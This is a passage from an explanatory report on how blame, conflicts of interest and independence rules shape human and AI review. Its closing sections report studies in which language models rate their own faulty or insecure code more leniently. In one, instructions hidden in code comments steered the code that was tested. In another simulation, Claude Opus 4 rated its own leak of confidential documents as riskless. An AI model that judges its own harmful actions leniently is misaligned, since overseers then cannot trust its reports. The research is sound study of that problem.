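Both false alarms and missed cancers were more common when the AI's result would stay on file, as the two-threshold model predicts, but only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when any disagreement will be on record.

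This is the most direct evidence that blame changes how people review AI, but it is limited. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, because a sixth had partly seen through the cover story. Each read eight false alarms, for a total of 40 readings, so the gap between 80.5% and 86% is about two readings. The radiologists also knew that they were in an experiment and that nobody could sue them, so a real risk of lawsuits might produce a larger effect.

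Wrong AI results raised the rate of unnecessary follow-ups by 29 percentage points even when those results would be deleted, and keeping a record of them added another 5.5 points. So fear of leaving evidence explains at most a small part of why radiologists in this experiment followed a mistaken AI. Automation bias, or a reasonable belief that the AI was usually right, probably explains more.

In a further session, the AI's results were still kept on file, but a box marked whatever the AI had found suspicious. The radiologists then missed 20.7% of the cancers in images that the AI had called normal, compared with 33% without the boxes. Those images had no boxes, so the researchers suggest that the boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for these. But this session always came last, so practice may have helped.

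### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Judges deciding on bail are more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining them. A crime committed by someone the judge released may be reported in the newspapers, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have behaved well if released.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky gave judges an official recommendation to point to. The state already scored defendants from 0 to 24 on the risk that they would miss court or be rearrested, based on facts such as earlier missed court dates. A court officer could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes. A law that took effect in June 2011 did not change the scoring, but it recommended that anyone rated low or moderate be released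 without money bail, which is a sum a defendant must post to get out of jail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. After the law, release without money bail rose 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, from a starting point of 31%.

That figure could be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14 and so got no recommendation. Judges were more likely to be lenient with those who scored 13, by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 points after it. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for that, the recommendation itself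 raised leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%, an increase of about 30% to 40%.

Albright explains this with a model close to the manager's. Let D be the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and let c_D be what that costs the judge. Let M be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and let c_M be the backlash. The judge demands money when:

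D × c_D < M × c_M

Albright attributes the result to protection from blame. Judges already had the risk levels, so their decisions should not have changed if the recommendation only gave them information about risk. But if it lowers c_M, because a judge can say that she followed the state's advice, fewer defendants will seem risky enough for money bail.

As a check, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these people are low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

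The study shows convincingly that the recommendation changed decisions by more than the information in it could explain. The evidence that blame was the reason is weaker, because Albright did not measure blame or ask judges about it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought courts should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have wanted to avoid the effort of giving a reason for departing from it. In another version of the abstract, posted on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website, Albright says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is also consistent with these explanations.

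Albright offers anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York said in court that bail reform had forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. In Kentucky, the legislature gave judges protection from blame, but they still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. Adding 15 points to 31% puts the share of these cases without money bail at 46%.

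Elections offer another test, since they change how closely the public watches a judge without telling her anything new about defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to normal. Missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little for safety. Judges may get tougher before an election even without an algorithm, though. The case that they were using the algorithm to avoid blame would be stronger with evidence that they also became more likely to follow its advice to release defendants.

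### Tennis officials who can be overruled in public

Blame can also change people's decisions when they decide before seeing the algorithm's result. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. The officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they could not have copied it.

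Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 589 matches with this review and 109 without it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often under review. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often. The researchers note that a mistaken "out" is more awkward to reverse because it stops the rally, and the umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument.

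Officials showed no sign of becoming less accurate overall. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, though that difference could be due to chance. So their threshold for calling a ball out seems to have risen while their eyesight and attention stayed about the same. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but evidence from within matches also supports this interpretation. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials tended to avoid repeating that kind of mistake.

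Whether this shift matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Almog and colleagues calculate that ignoring the shift understates the value of review if both mistakes are equally bad, but overstates it if a wrong "in" does more than about four times as much damage as a wrong "out". A firm that audits its claims reviewers with a second AI could have the same problem, because the reviewers would learn to avoid whichever mistakes the audit makes most embarrassing.

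### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can act like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the tank. Operators misread the signals they had and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, even though the plant's managers had known about clogged filters for weeks and the control room made it hard to tell what was going wrong. The operators did make the accident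 worse, but Elish objects that attention didn't extend to the managers or the design of the control room.

Well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, but experiments have tested whether people blame operators more than machines. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked participants about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The average blame rating for a machine as main driver was 68 when the backup was also a machine and 57 when the backup was a human. This pattern did not appear in a further study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and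 hitting five.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something similar in office work. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which member was at fault. Across four studies, they gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the colleague was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that an AI has less freedom to act differently.

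Legal rules may push more blame onto people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the person using the AI rather than to the company that deployed it.

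Other experiments found no such pattern. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), participants blamed AI and human agents about equally for the same task in bail decisions. Nguyen and colleagues also mention work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. People seem most likely to blame the human more than the machine when the two share a failure, as when a reviewer approves an AI's mistake. It is harder to say whether they blame the reviewer too much, because the bank scenarios had no correct answer, and a reviewer whose only job was to catch the error may deserve more of the blame than the system that made it.

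Blame makes a reviewer defer to AI only if it is heavier when she disagreed with the AI, so being a crumple zone is not enough by itself. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) warns that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may end up with all the liability. If she faces the same heavy blame whether or not she agreed with the AI, agreeing gives her no protection. In the manager's model, raising B from 10 to 20 regardless of what the checker said would lower the manager's single threshold from 17% to 9%. She would send back more sound drafts, but would give the checker's opinion no more weight than it deserved as evidence.

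Reviewers' own sense of responsibility can also differ from the blame they get from others. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone while an AI ruled out some of their possible responses. Those left with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those left with two or more. An outsider who sees a human name on the approval might not take the lack of options into account.

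### When the AI is right more often than the reviewer

Deferring to an AI is reasonable if the AI is usually right and the reviewer usually isn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were also more accurate with the AI than without it when the AI was right. If most overrides are mistakes, pressure to agree could prevent a lot of harm, whatever the reviewer's motive for agreeing.

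A recommendation could also correct a bias in what the reviewer cares about. Judges who fear bad publicity may detain too many people, and a recommendation that makes release less risky for them may bring their decisions closer to what the state wants. Albright makes this point about recommendations in general.

But fear of blame discourages good overrides as much as bad ones. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

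A reviewer can also be useful when she is less accurate than the AI. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the checker had a d′ of about 2.1, well above the manager's 1.5. With the same blame either way, the two together caught 82 faults and wrongly flagged 67 sound drafts, compared with 80 and 90 for the checker alone. The manager helped because her mistakes were independent of the checker's. If she tended to miss the same faults, she would add less, and the case for simply following the checker would be stronger.

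So the firm needs to know how her overrides turn out, which it can't tell from her overall accuracy. It could have someone recheck a sample of the drafts on which she and the checker disagreed, without saying who took which side. If her overrides usually make things worse, the firm could stop her from overriding the checker on those kinds of draft, which would be more honest than letting her do it and then punishing her for it. If they usually help, the firm should make sure she isn't blamed more for missing a fault because the checker had flagged it.

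## Financial auditors and the rules against reviewing one's own work

If the insurance company wants someone to recheck the claims manager's decisions, it has to decide who is independent enough to do it. Financial auditing has spent the longest developing rules on this. An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors and lenders, but the company pays the auditor, whose firm may have helped produce the figures. Auditors review companies, so their experience applies to AI only by analogy. US bank supervisors' guidance on checking statistical models is more directly relevant because it also covers some AI.

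### Threats to an auditor's judgment

Suppose an accounting firm designs a system that values a bank's hard-to-sell loans, and then audits the bank's accounts, which contain those values. If the auditors decide the loans are overvalued, they are also finding fault with their own firm's system. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA (2025), calls this a self-review threat. Its ethics code defines this as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work, done by her or a colleague in her firm, when she relies on it for a new judgment.

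The code lists four other threats, and all of them could arise even if the firm had never touched the system:

- Self-interest: the firm might go easy on the bank to keep a large fee.
- Advocacy: after arguing the bank's side in a tax dispute, the firm might find it hard to be neutral.
- Familiarity: a partner who has worked with the bank's managers for years might believe them too readily.
- Intimidation: the managers might threaten to hire another auditor.

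The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Bringing in a new partner avoids the problem of old friendships at the bank, but she still belongs to the firm that built the system. The definition also covers colleagues' work, so it applies to an auditor who has never met the designers. Including colleagues seems sensible given the hiring experiment in which employees favoured whomever their manager had picked.

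Before selling a service to an audit client, a firm must ask whether the results could affect the client's accounts and whether its auditors would then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both could happen and the client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, the firm may not provide the service. For other clients, it can often provide the service by using separate staff or a reviewer who had no part in the work. Even with these safeguards, it may not provide a valuation that is both highly subjective and large enough to matter to the accounts.

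IESBA holds that no safeguard can make self-review acceptable at a listed company. It bases this stricter rule on the public's higher expectations of the auditor's independence there, not on a claim that auditors of listed companies are more biased. The code requires auditors to be independent and to look independent, and a separate team may do more to make them independent than to make them look it. A firm that borrows the rule for AI review should know whether it is getting actual independence or the appearance of it.

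### What Sarbanes-Oxley bans and requires

The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Act, a firm that audits a listed company may not also keep its books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. The Act also bans several other services, including legal work and investment banking. An auditor can still sell services the Act doesn't ban, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

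The audit committee is a group of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes this committee responsible for hiring and paying the auditor and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The Act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

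Partners have to rotate as well. The Act limits the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five years in a row. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, added limits for other partners and set how long everyone must stay away, as a staff answer reproduced by PwC (2003) explains. The international code is looser for the most senior people:

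| Partner | US limit | US time away | International limit | International time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the audit | 5 years | 5 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| Reviews the audit | 5 years | 5 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Other senior audit partners | 7 years | 2 years | 7 years | 2 years |

When audit partners rotate, the work usually stays inside the same firm, unlike under the rule for loan officers in Argentina. A new partner who reports a predecessor's mistake exposes her own firm to lawsuits, so she has less reason to report it than a new loan officer did.

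Under the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), an auditor is also not independent if an audit partner earns money for selling the client other services, although the client still pays for the audit itself.

### The argument that auditors do not notice their bias

The SEC's rule on pay addresses an incentive that investors complained about after the collapse of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain that overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. The investors contended that the audit partner was eager for business because his firm had denied him extra profit-sharing after he sold too few services. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein open their 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, with this case, but they think deliberate collusion explains very few failed audits.

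Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that bias affects an auditor while she is still weighing the evidence. In their account, she sincerely reaches the conclusion that suits her client, so she has no lie to feel guilty about and sees no reason to fear punishment. The usual view is that auditors form an unbiased opinion and then decide whether to report it, which implies that appeals to conscience and the threat of prison should help.

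Their main evidence comes from experiments based on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same documents and privately predicted what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay for the other side. Participants who were told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but didn't expect to show it themselves.

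The bias did shrink substantially when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the documents, and almost every pair quickly agreed on a settlement. This fits the accountability experiment in which people thought more self-critically before they took a position than after. It also suggests that when the insurance company chooses between two claims tools, it could have a reviewer grade unlabelled letters from both before she learns which one her boss prefers.

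The article also explains why auditing might make the bias worse. An auditor knows the managers whom a bad report would hurt, but she will never meet most of the investors who would lose money from a falsely good one. A bad report may lose her the client next month, whereas a lawsuit over a falsely good one might come years later or not at all. Accounting standards also leave room for judgment. Because a company's finances often deteriorate gradually, each year's accounts look much like those she approved the year before. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call their version of this account "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

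In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, their testimony to the SEC, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the regulator to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. That goes further than the evidence supports. A penalty cannot make someone notice a bias she is unaware of, but it can make her open another file. The loan officers in India did so when bad approvals cost them money, and the students in the flight simulator checked more instruments. Penalties could improve an audit in the same way, even if the auditor still believed she had been fair.

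### Advisers paid for accuracy

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases about a company's accounting, in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the auditor's role approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

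The role made a difference even though nobody in the study had a real client or a fee at stake. The participants also had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction in the Enron affair (the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction), and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the study had no neutral group or correct answer for comparison, so it can't show whether the auditors were too lenient or the investor's advisers too strict.

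Some participants worked out their own figure before deciding whether to accept the company's. Doing so made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already knew whom they were working for.

The next two experiments used members of the public and offered money for accuracy. In each experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each of them. All four read the same report on a company called E-Settle. The advisers first reported to their clients and then gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of finance and accounting professors had settled on.

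The advisers' valuations still favoured their own side. The advisers also had to say how much their role had shifted their valuation, and the last column shows the sum of the two sides' answers.

| What the experiment varied | Seller's advisers | Buyer's advisers | Gap | Gap the advisers put down to their roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How advisers were paid | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million | $1.0 million |
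| How well advisers knew their clients | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |

So the advisers knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much. In the second of these experiments, the advisers could also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors'. Of the advisers, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

In the experiment on pay, some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped for an extra payment at the client's discretion. Their private valuations did not differ clearly between the three schemes. Whether advisers had chatted with their clients, merely sat beside them or never met them also made no clear difference. The valuations of advisers who never met their clients leaned toward the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this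 difference could be due to chance. Each experiment had only 56 advisers split among six groups, so a moderate effect of money or friendship could easily have gone unnoticed.

If the result holds, it weakens the case for partner rotation, since a new partner takes on the same role for the same client. It also supports the ban on acting for a client while auditing it.

But the experiments don't show that paying for accuracy is useless. Every adviser could earn the $3, so nobody knows how biased they would have been without it. The sum was also small. In the hiring experiment, managers paid for accuracy stopped favoring the people they had picked. Moore and colleagues add that advisers may have kept their private figures close to their public ones to seem consistent. Unlike real auditors, the participants didn't face punishment for fraud. They also weren't checking their own or their firm's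 work, so the experiments are better evidence about advocacy than about self-review.

### Whether selling other services makes audits worse

Studies of company records disagree about whether self-review does harm. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the auditor fees that US companies had to start disclosing in 2001. Companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also made larger accounting adjustments of a kind managers can use to shape reported profits.

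Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, re-examined the same question with a measure that adjusted for each company's performance. They found no systematic evidence that buying more nonaudit services led to worse audits.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied services closer to the valuation system example. They looked at companies that had to correct their published accounts, and found no clear link between corrections and the fees paid to the auditor for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, while those that bought services the records did not specify had more.

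Comparing companies that buy consulting from their auditor with those that don't can mislead, because companies choose which services to buy. Imagine 1,000 companies, half of them with complicated accounts. Whether or not they buy consulting from their auditor, 8% of the complicated companies and 2% of the simple ones publish a serious error. If 300 of the complicated companies buy consulting but only 100 of the simple ones do, the buyers have 26 errors among 400 companies, or 6.5%, while the others have 24 among 600, or 4%. Consulting looks harmful, but the buyers' rate is higher only because a larger share of them have complicated accounts.

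Selection can also hide harm. A conscientious finance chief may both buy tax advice from the auditor and keep honest books, which would make the advice appear to prevent errors. Researchers can adjust for a company's size or debts more easily than for how conscientious its finance chief is. Corrections are also an imperfect measure, because a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds. An auditor who overlooks her own firm's mistakes might lead to fewer corrections than one who reports them.

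The field evidence does not establish that the banned services damaged audits, but it is also too weak to show that they were safe. Sarbanes-Oxley made the question harder to settle, since auditors of US listed companies can no longer sell those services to the companies they audit. The bans are best understood as a fairly inexpensive precaution, because a company can buy its valuation system from a firm other than its auditor. An organisation that uses AI could take the same precaution at a similar cost by having one vendor build its claims tool and another test it.

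### What the outsider does not know

Requiring independence has a greater downside when it excludes a reviewer who knows the client. The MIT Sloan Management Review article acknowledges that what a firm learns in one part of its work for a client can help with another. The consultants who built the valuation system know which assumptions were guesses, while an outside auditor has to find out.

This is one reason Congress did not require companies to change audit firms and instead used the Act to order a study of the idea. *A New Spin for Audit* (Treasury & Risk, 2011) also mentions heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. In the resulting study, *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the US General Accounting Office doubted that compulsory rotation was the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Nearly all the largest firms told the office that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more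 under such a rule. The firms had their own reasons to oppose the rule, but a new auditor does have a lot to learn.

Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a company, and found no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship. The auditor's inexperience with the company may explain the early risk, but a company planning fraud may also prefer a new auditor, which is another selection problem.

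Some of the rules make allowances for scarce knowledge. The SEC can exempt certain small accounting firms from partner rotation. IESBA lets a partner stay longer if the firm has few people with the right expertise, provided a regulator agrees and sets other requirements, such as regular outside review. A departing partner may also discuss the last year's work with the new team. An organisation with only one engineer who understands its AI system could similarly have her explain the system to an outside reviewer who makes the final decision.

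Reviewers also need to be checked. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to regulate auditors, adopted a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### Bank models and AI

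Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose, and a model's builders may be slow to see its faults. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks to assign validation, which tests whether a model works as intended, to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent party had to review that work critically.

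These validators usually worked for the same bank as the developers. That would still be self-review under the accountants' code, which counts a colleague's work as one's own. The bank supervisors accepted less independence, but the validators could see the model's code and talk to its developers.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the supervisors withdrew the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. These experts need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but the bank has to work out how much independence is enough. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the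 review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

A separate department that doesn't understand the model will miss its faults, however independent it is. But a bank can check who reports to whom more easily than it can measure how rigorous a review is, and the experiments on advisers suggest that people overestimate their own objectivity. A reviewer's confidence that she can judge a close colleague's model objectively is therefore weak evidence that she can.

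The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

It covers, for example, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. They let each bank decide what controls those systems need. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

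If the claims manager worked at a large bank, the guidance would therefore cover a model that scored each claim for fraud but not the tool that drafts her letters. She could choose the drafting tool, run it and approve its work without departing from the guidance, so it would be up to the bank to separate those jobs.

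## AI models that check their own work, alone and in teams

The insurance company could also ask an AI model to check the claims letters, and the easiest model to ask is the one that wrote them. Programmers already do this when they have a coding tool review a change it wrote to their program. Experiments on such models study AI review directly rather than by analogy. But a model does not answer for results as an employee does. It has no bonus or job to lose if a faulty letter goes out, and it doesn't have to admit to a boss that it bought the wrong tool. Researchers can still vary who wrote the work, who appears to have written it, and whose job it is to check.

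### The same work in a new conversation and as the model's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and computer actions, mostly from 0 to 10. The paper reports ten models but lists eleven, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both were released in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Each model saw the same item in different places in a conversation. In the neutral version, the researchers started a new conversation and put the item in the user's message, as if the user wanted an opinion on it. In the same-turn version, the model produced the item and rated it within one reply. In the later-turn version, the item appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

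The clearest results are about whether code works. The models wrote patches (proposed fixes) for real problems in open-source software, and each project's own tests showed whether a patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so there would be enough bad patches to find.

They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always rates working patches above failing ones scores 1.

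The table gives the results for patches that GPT-5 both wrote and rated. The last two columns are calculated from the AUROC by assuming two equally wide bell curves, so that AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it.

| How GPT-5 saw its patch | AUROC | Equivalent d′ | Failing patches caught, of 100, if it wrongly flags 10 of 100 working ones |
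|---|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 3.3 | 98 |
| In the reply that produced it | 0.89 | 1.7 | 67 |
| As its own earlier reply | 0.92 | 2.0 | 76 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart. If it had added two points to the rating of everything it wrote, working patches would still have outranked failing ones and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99. A firm could then have corrected for the leniency by raising the pass mark.

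GPT-5 was also capable of judging the code, since it separated the same patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. This comparison wasn't possible for people who chose a division or a new employee, because nobody could show them their own choice as if a stranger had made it.

The researchers found the same leniency in other tests, on safety. They hid instructions in code comments that told the models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that followed those instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work. All these patches were insecure, so this test can't show whether the models became worse at recognising insecure code or just more willing to approve anything.

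In a simulation where models handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral version, but 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

### What didn't cause the leniency, and what didn't cure it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect on how the model rated it. They showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and said that the model had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who had. A model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between these versions. Removing the words "your letter" from a prompt will therefore achieve little if the letter is still in the conversation as the model's own reply.

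*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives labels a larger role, reporting that they can bias AI judges in both directions. The effect of a label may depend on the task or the model, but Khullar and colleagues found that a strong bias can occur without one.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer about insecure code before giving its rating did not consistently reduce the bias either.

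Nobody yet knows what causes it. Khullar and colleagues compare it to the commitment people showed in Staw's investment experiment, and suggest that training a model to behave coherently may distort its judgment of what it has just done. The comparison has limits. When Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to o4-mini, the model put slightly less money into its own failing choice than into a predecessor's.

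### Why tests on other models' work miss the problem

A developer would normally test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, because she can reuse them and already knows the right answers. Suppose she plans to ask Claude Sonnet 4, in a follow-up question, to check its own patches. For the test, she takes patches that GPT-5 wrote, inserts them into conversations as if Claude had written them, and asks Claude to rate them.

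Khullar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.99 on this kind of test. From a result like that, the developer would conclude that her follow-up question works as well as a new conversation. But if Claude rates its own patches the way GPT-5 rated its own, the AUROC in real use will be nearer 0.9. She will also let through more failing patches than she planned, because she set the pass mark using ratings that were not inflated.

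The bias was generally strongest when a model rated work it had actually written, and it often disappeared when the researchers inserted another model's work instead. A bad prompt alone can't explain this, because it should have distorted both sets of ratings. The models seem to respond to something in their own output, but the study doesn't show what.

There were exceptions. Models also rated some risky computer actions more leniently when the actions appeared as their own, even though they had not produced them. When essays the models had not written were made to look like their own, three of ten models judged them less harmful on average, and seven judged them more harmful. The result for code therefore doesn't mean that models are lenient toward everything that appears in their half of the conversation.

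To remedy this, the developer can copy the work into a new conversation, with a record of what the model did if the reviewer needs it, and ask for the rating there. Follow-up questions are popular because they are easy to program and cheaper to run, since the computer can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. The developer has to weigh that saving against the extra faults she would miss. If she still prefers follow-up questions, she should at least test the model on work it has just produced.

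Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short tasks, so the size of the effect over a long job with hundreds of steps is unknown. They had few cases of models doing something seriously harmful without heavy prompting. They could measure a loss of accuracy only for code correctness, though they suspect the loss was similar elsewhere.

They see their results as extending earlier research on a "self-correction blind spot". *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models fixed errors that came from outside but failed to fix identical errors in their own output. That finding is consistent with theirs, but it concerns whether a model corrects its work, not how the model rates it. The claims tool could accurately rate its faulty letter 4 out of 10 and then send it back unchanged, and the customer would still get a faulty letter.

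### Preferring its own answer to someone else's

A new conversation doesn't solve self-preference, a separate problem in which a model favours its own output over that of people or other models. Self-preference involves a choice between different items, rather than the rating of a single item as in self-attribution bias, so the model may be right that its own is better.

Khullar and colleagues recount that in 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this ability was linked to favouring it. Other research from that year suggested that models prefer text in which they can easily predict the next word. A model can easily predict its own writing, so it could favour that writing without recognising it.

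*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' preference for their own answers is deserved. It used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, without seeing which model had written which. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges often favour whichever comes first.

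When choosing between their own answer and another, models that answered more questions correctly chose their own more often, and those choices were usually correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen model was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions. The model alone is right on 90, and the rival alone is right on the other 10. If the model chooses its own answer on all 90 and on nine of the 10, it is correct in 90 of those 99 choices, or 91%, but it has caught only one of its 10 mistakes. A firm that wants a reviewer to catch mistakes should pay more attention to the share of mistakes caught.

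Even that figure doesn't prove that the model favours itself. A model that gets a sum wrong may make the same mistake when it checks the sum, and would then accept the wrong answer whoever had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing judges with stand-ins of similar ability. This reduced the measured self-preference on maths problems by almost 99% on average, but on factual questions seven of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for themselves.

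Much of the apparent favouritism in maths may therefore have come from the reviewer making the same mistakes as the author. Hiding the author's name wouldn't make the reviewer better at maths, so a reviewer that makes different mistakes would be more useful.

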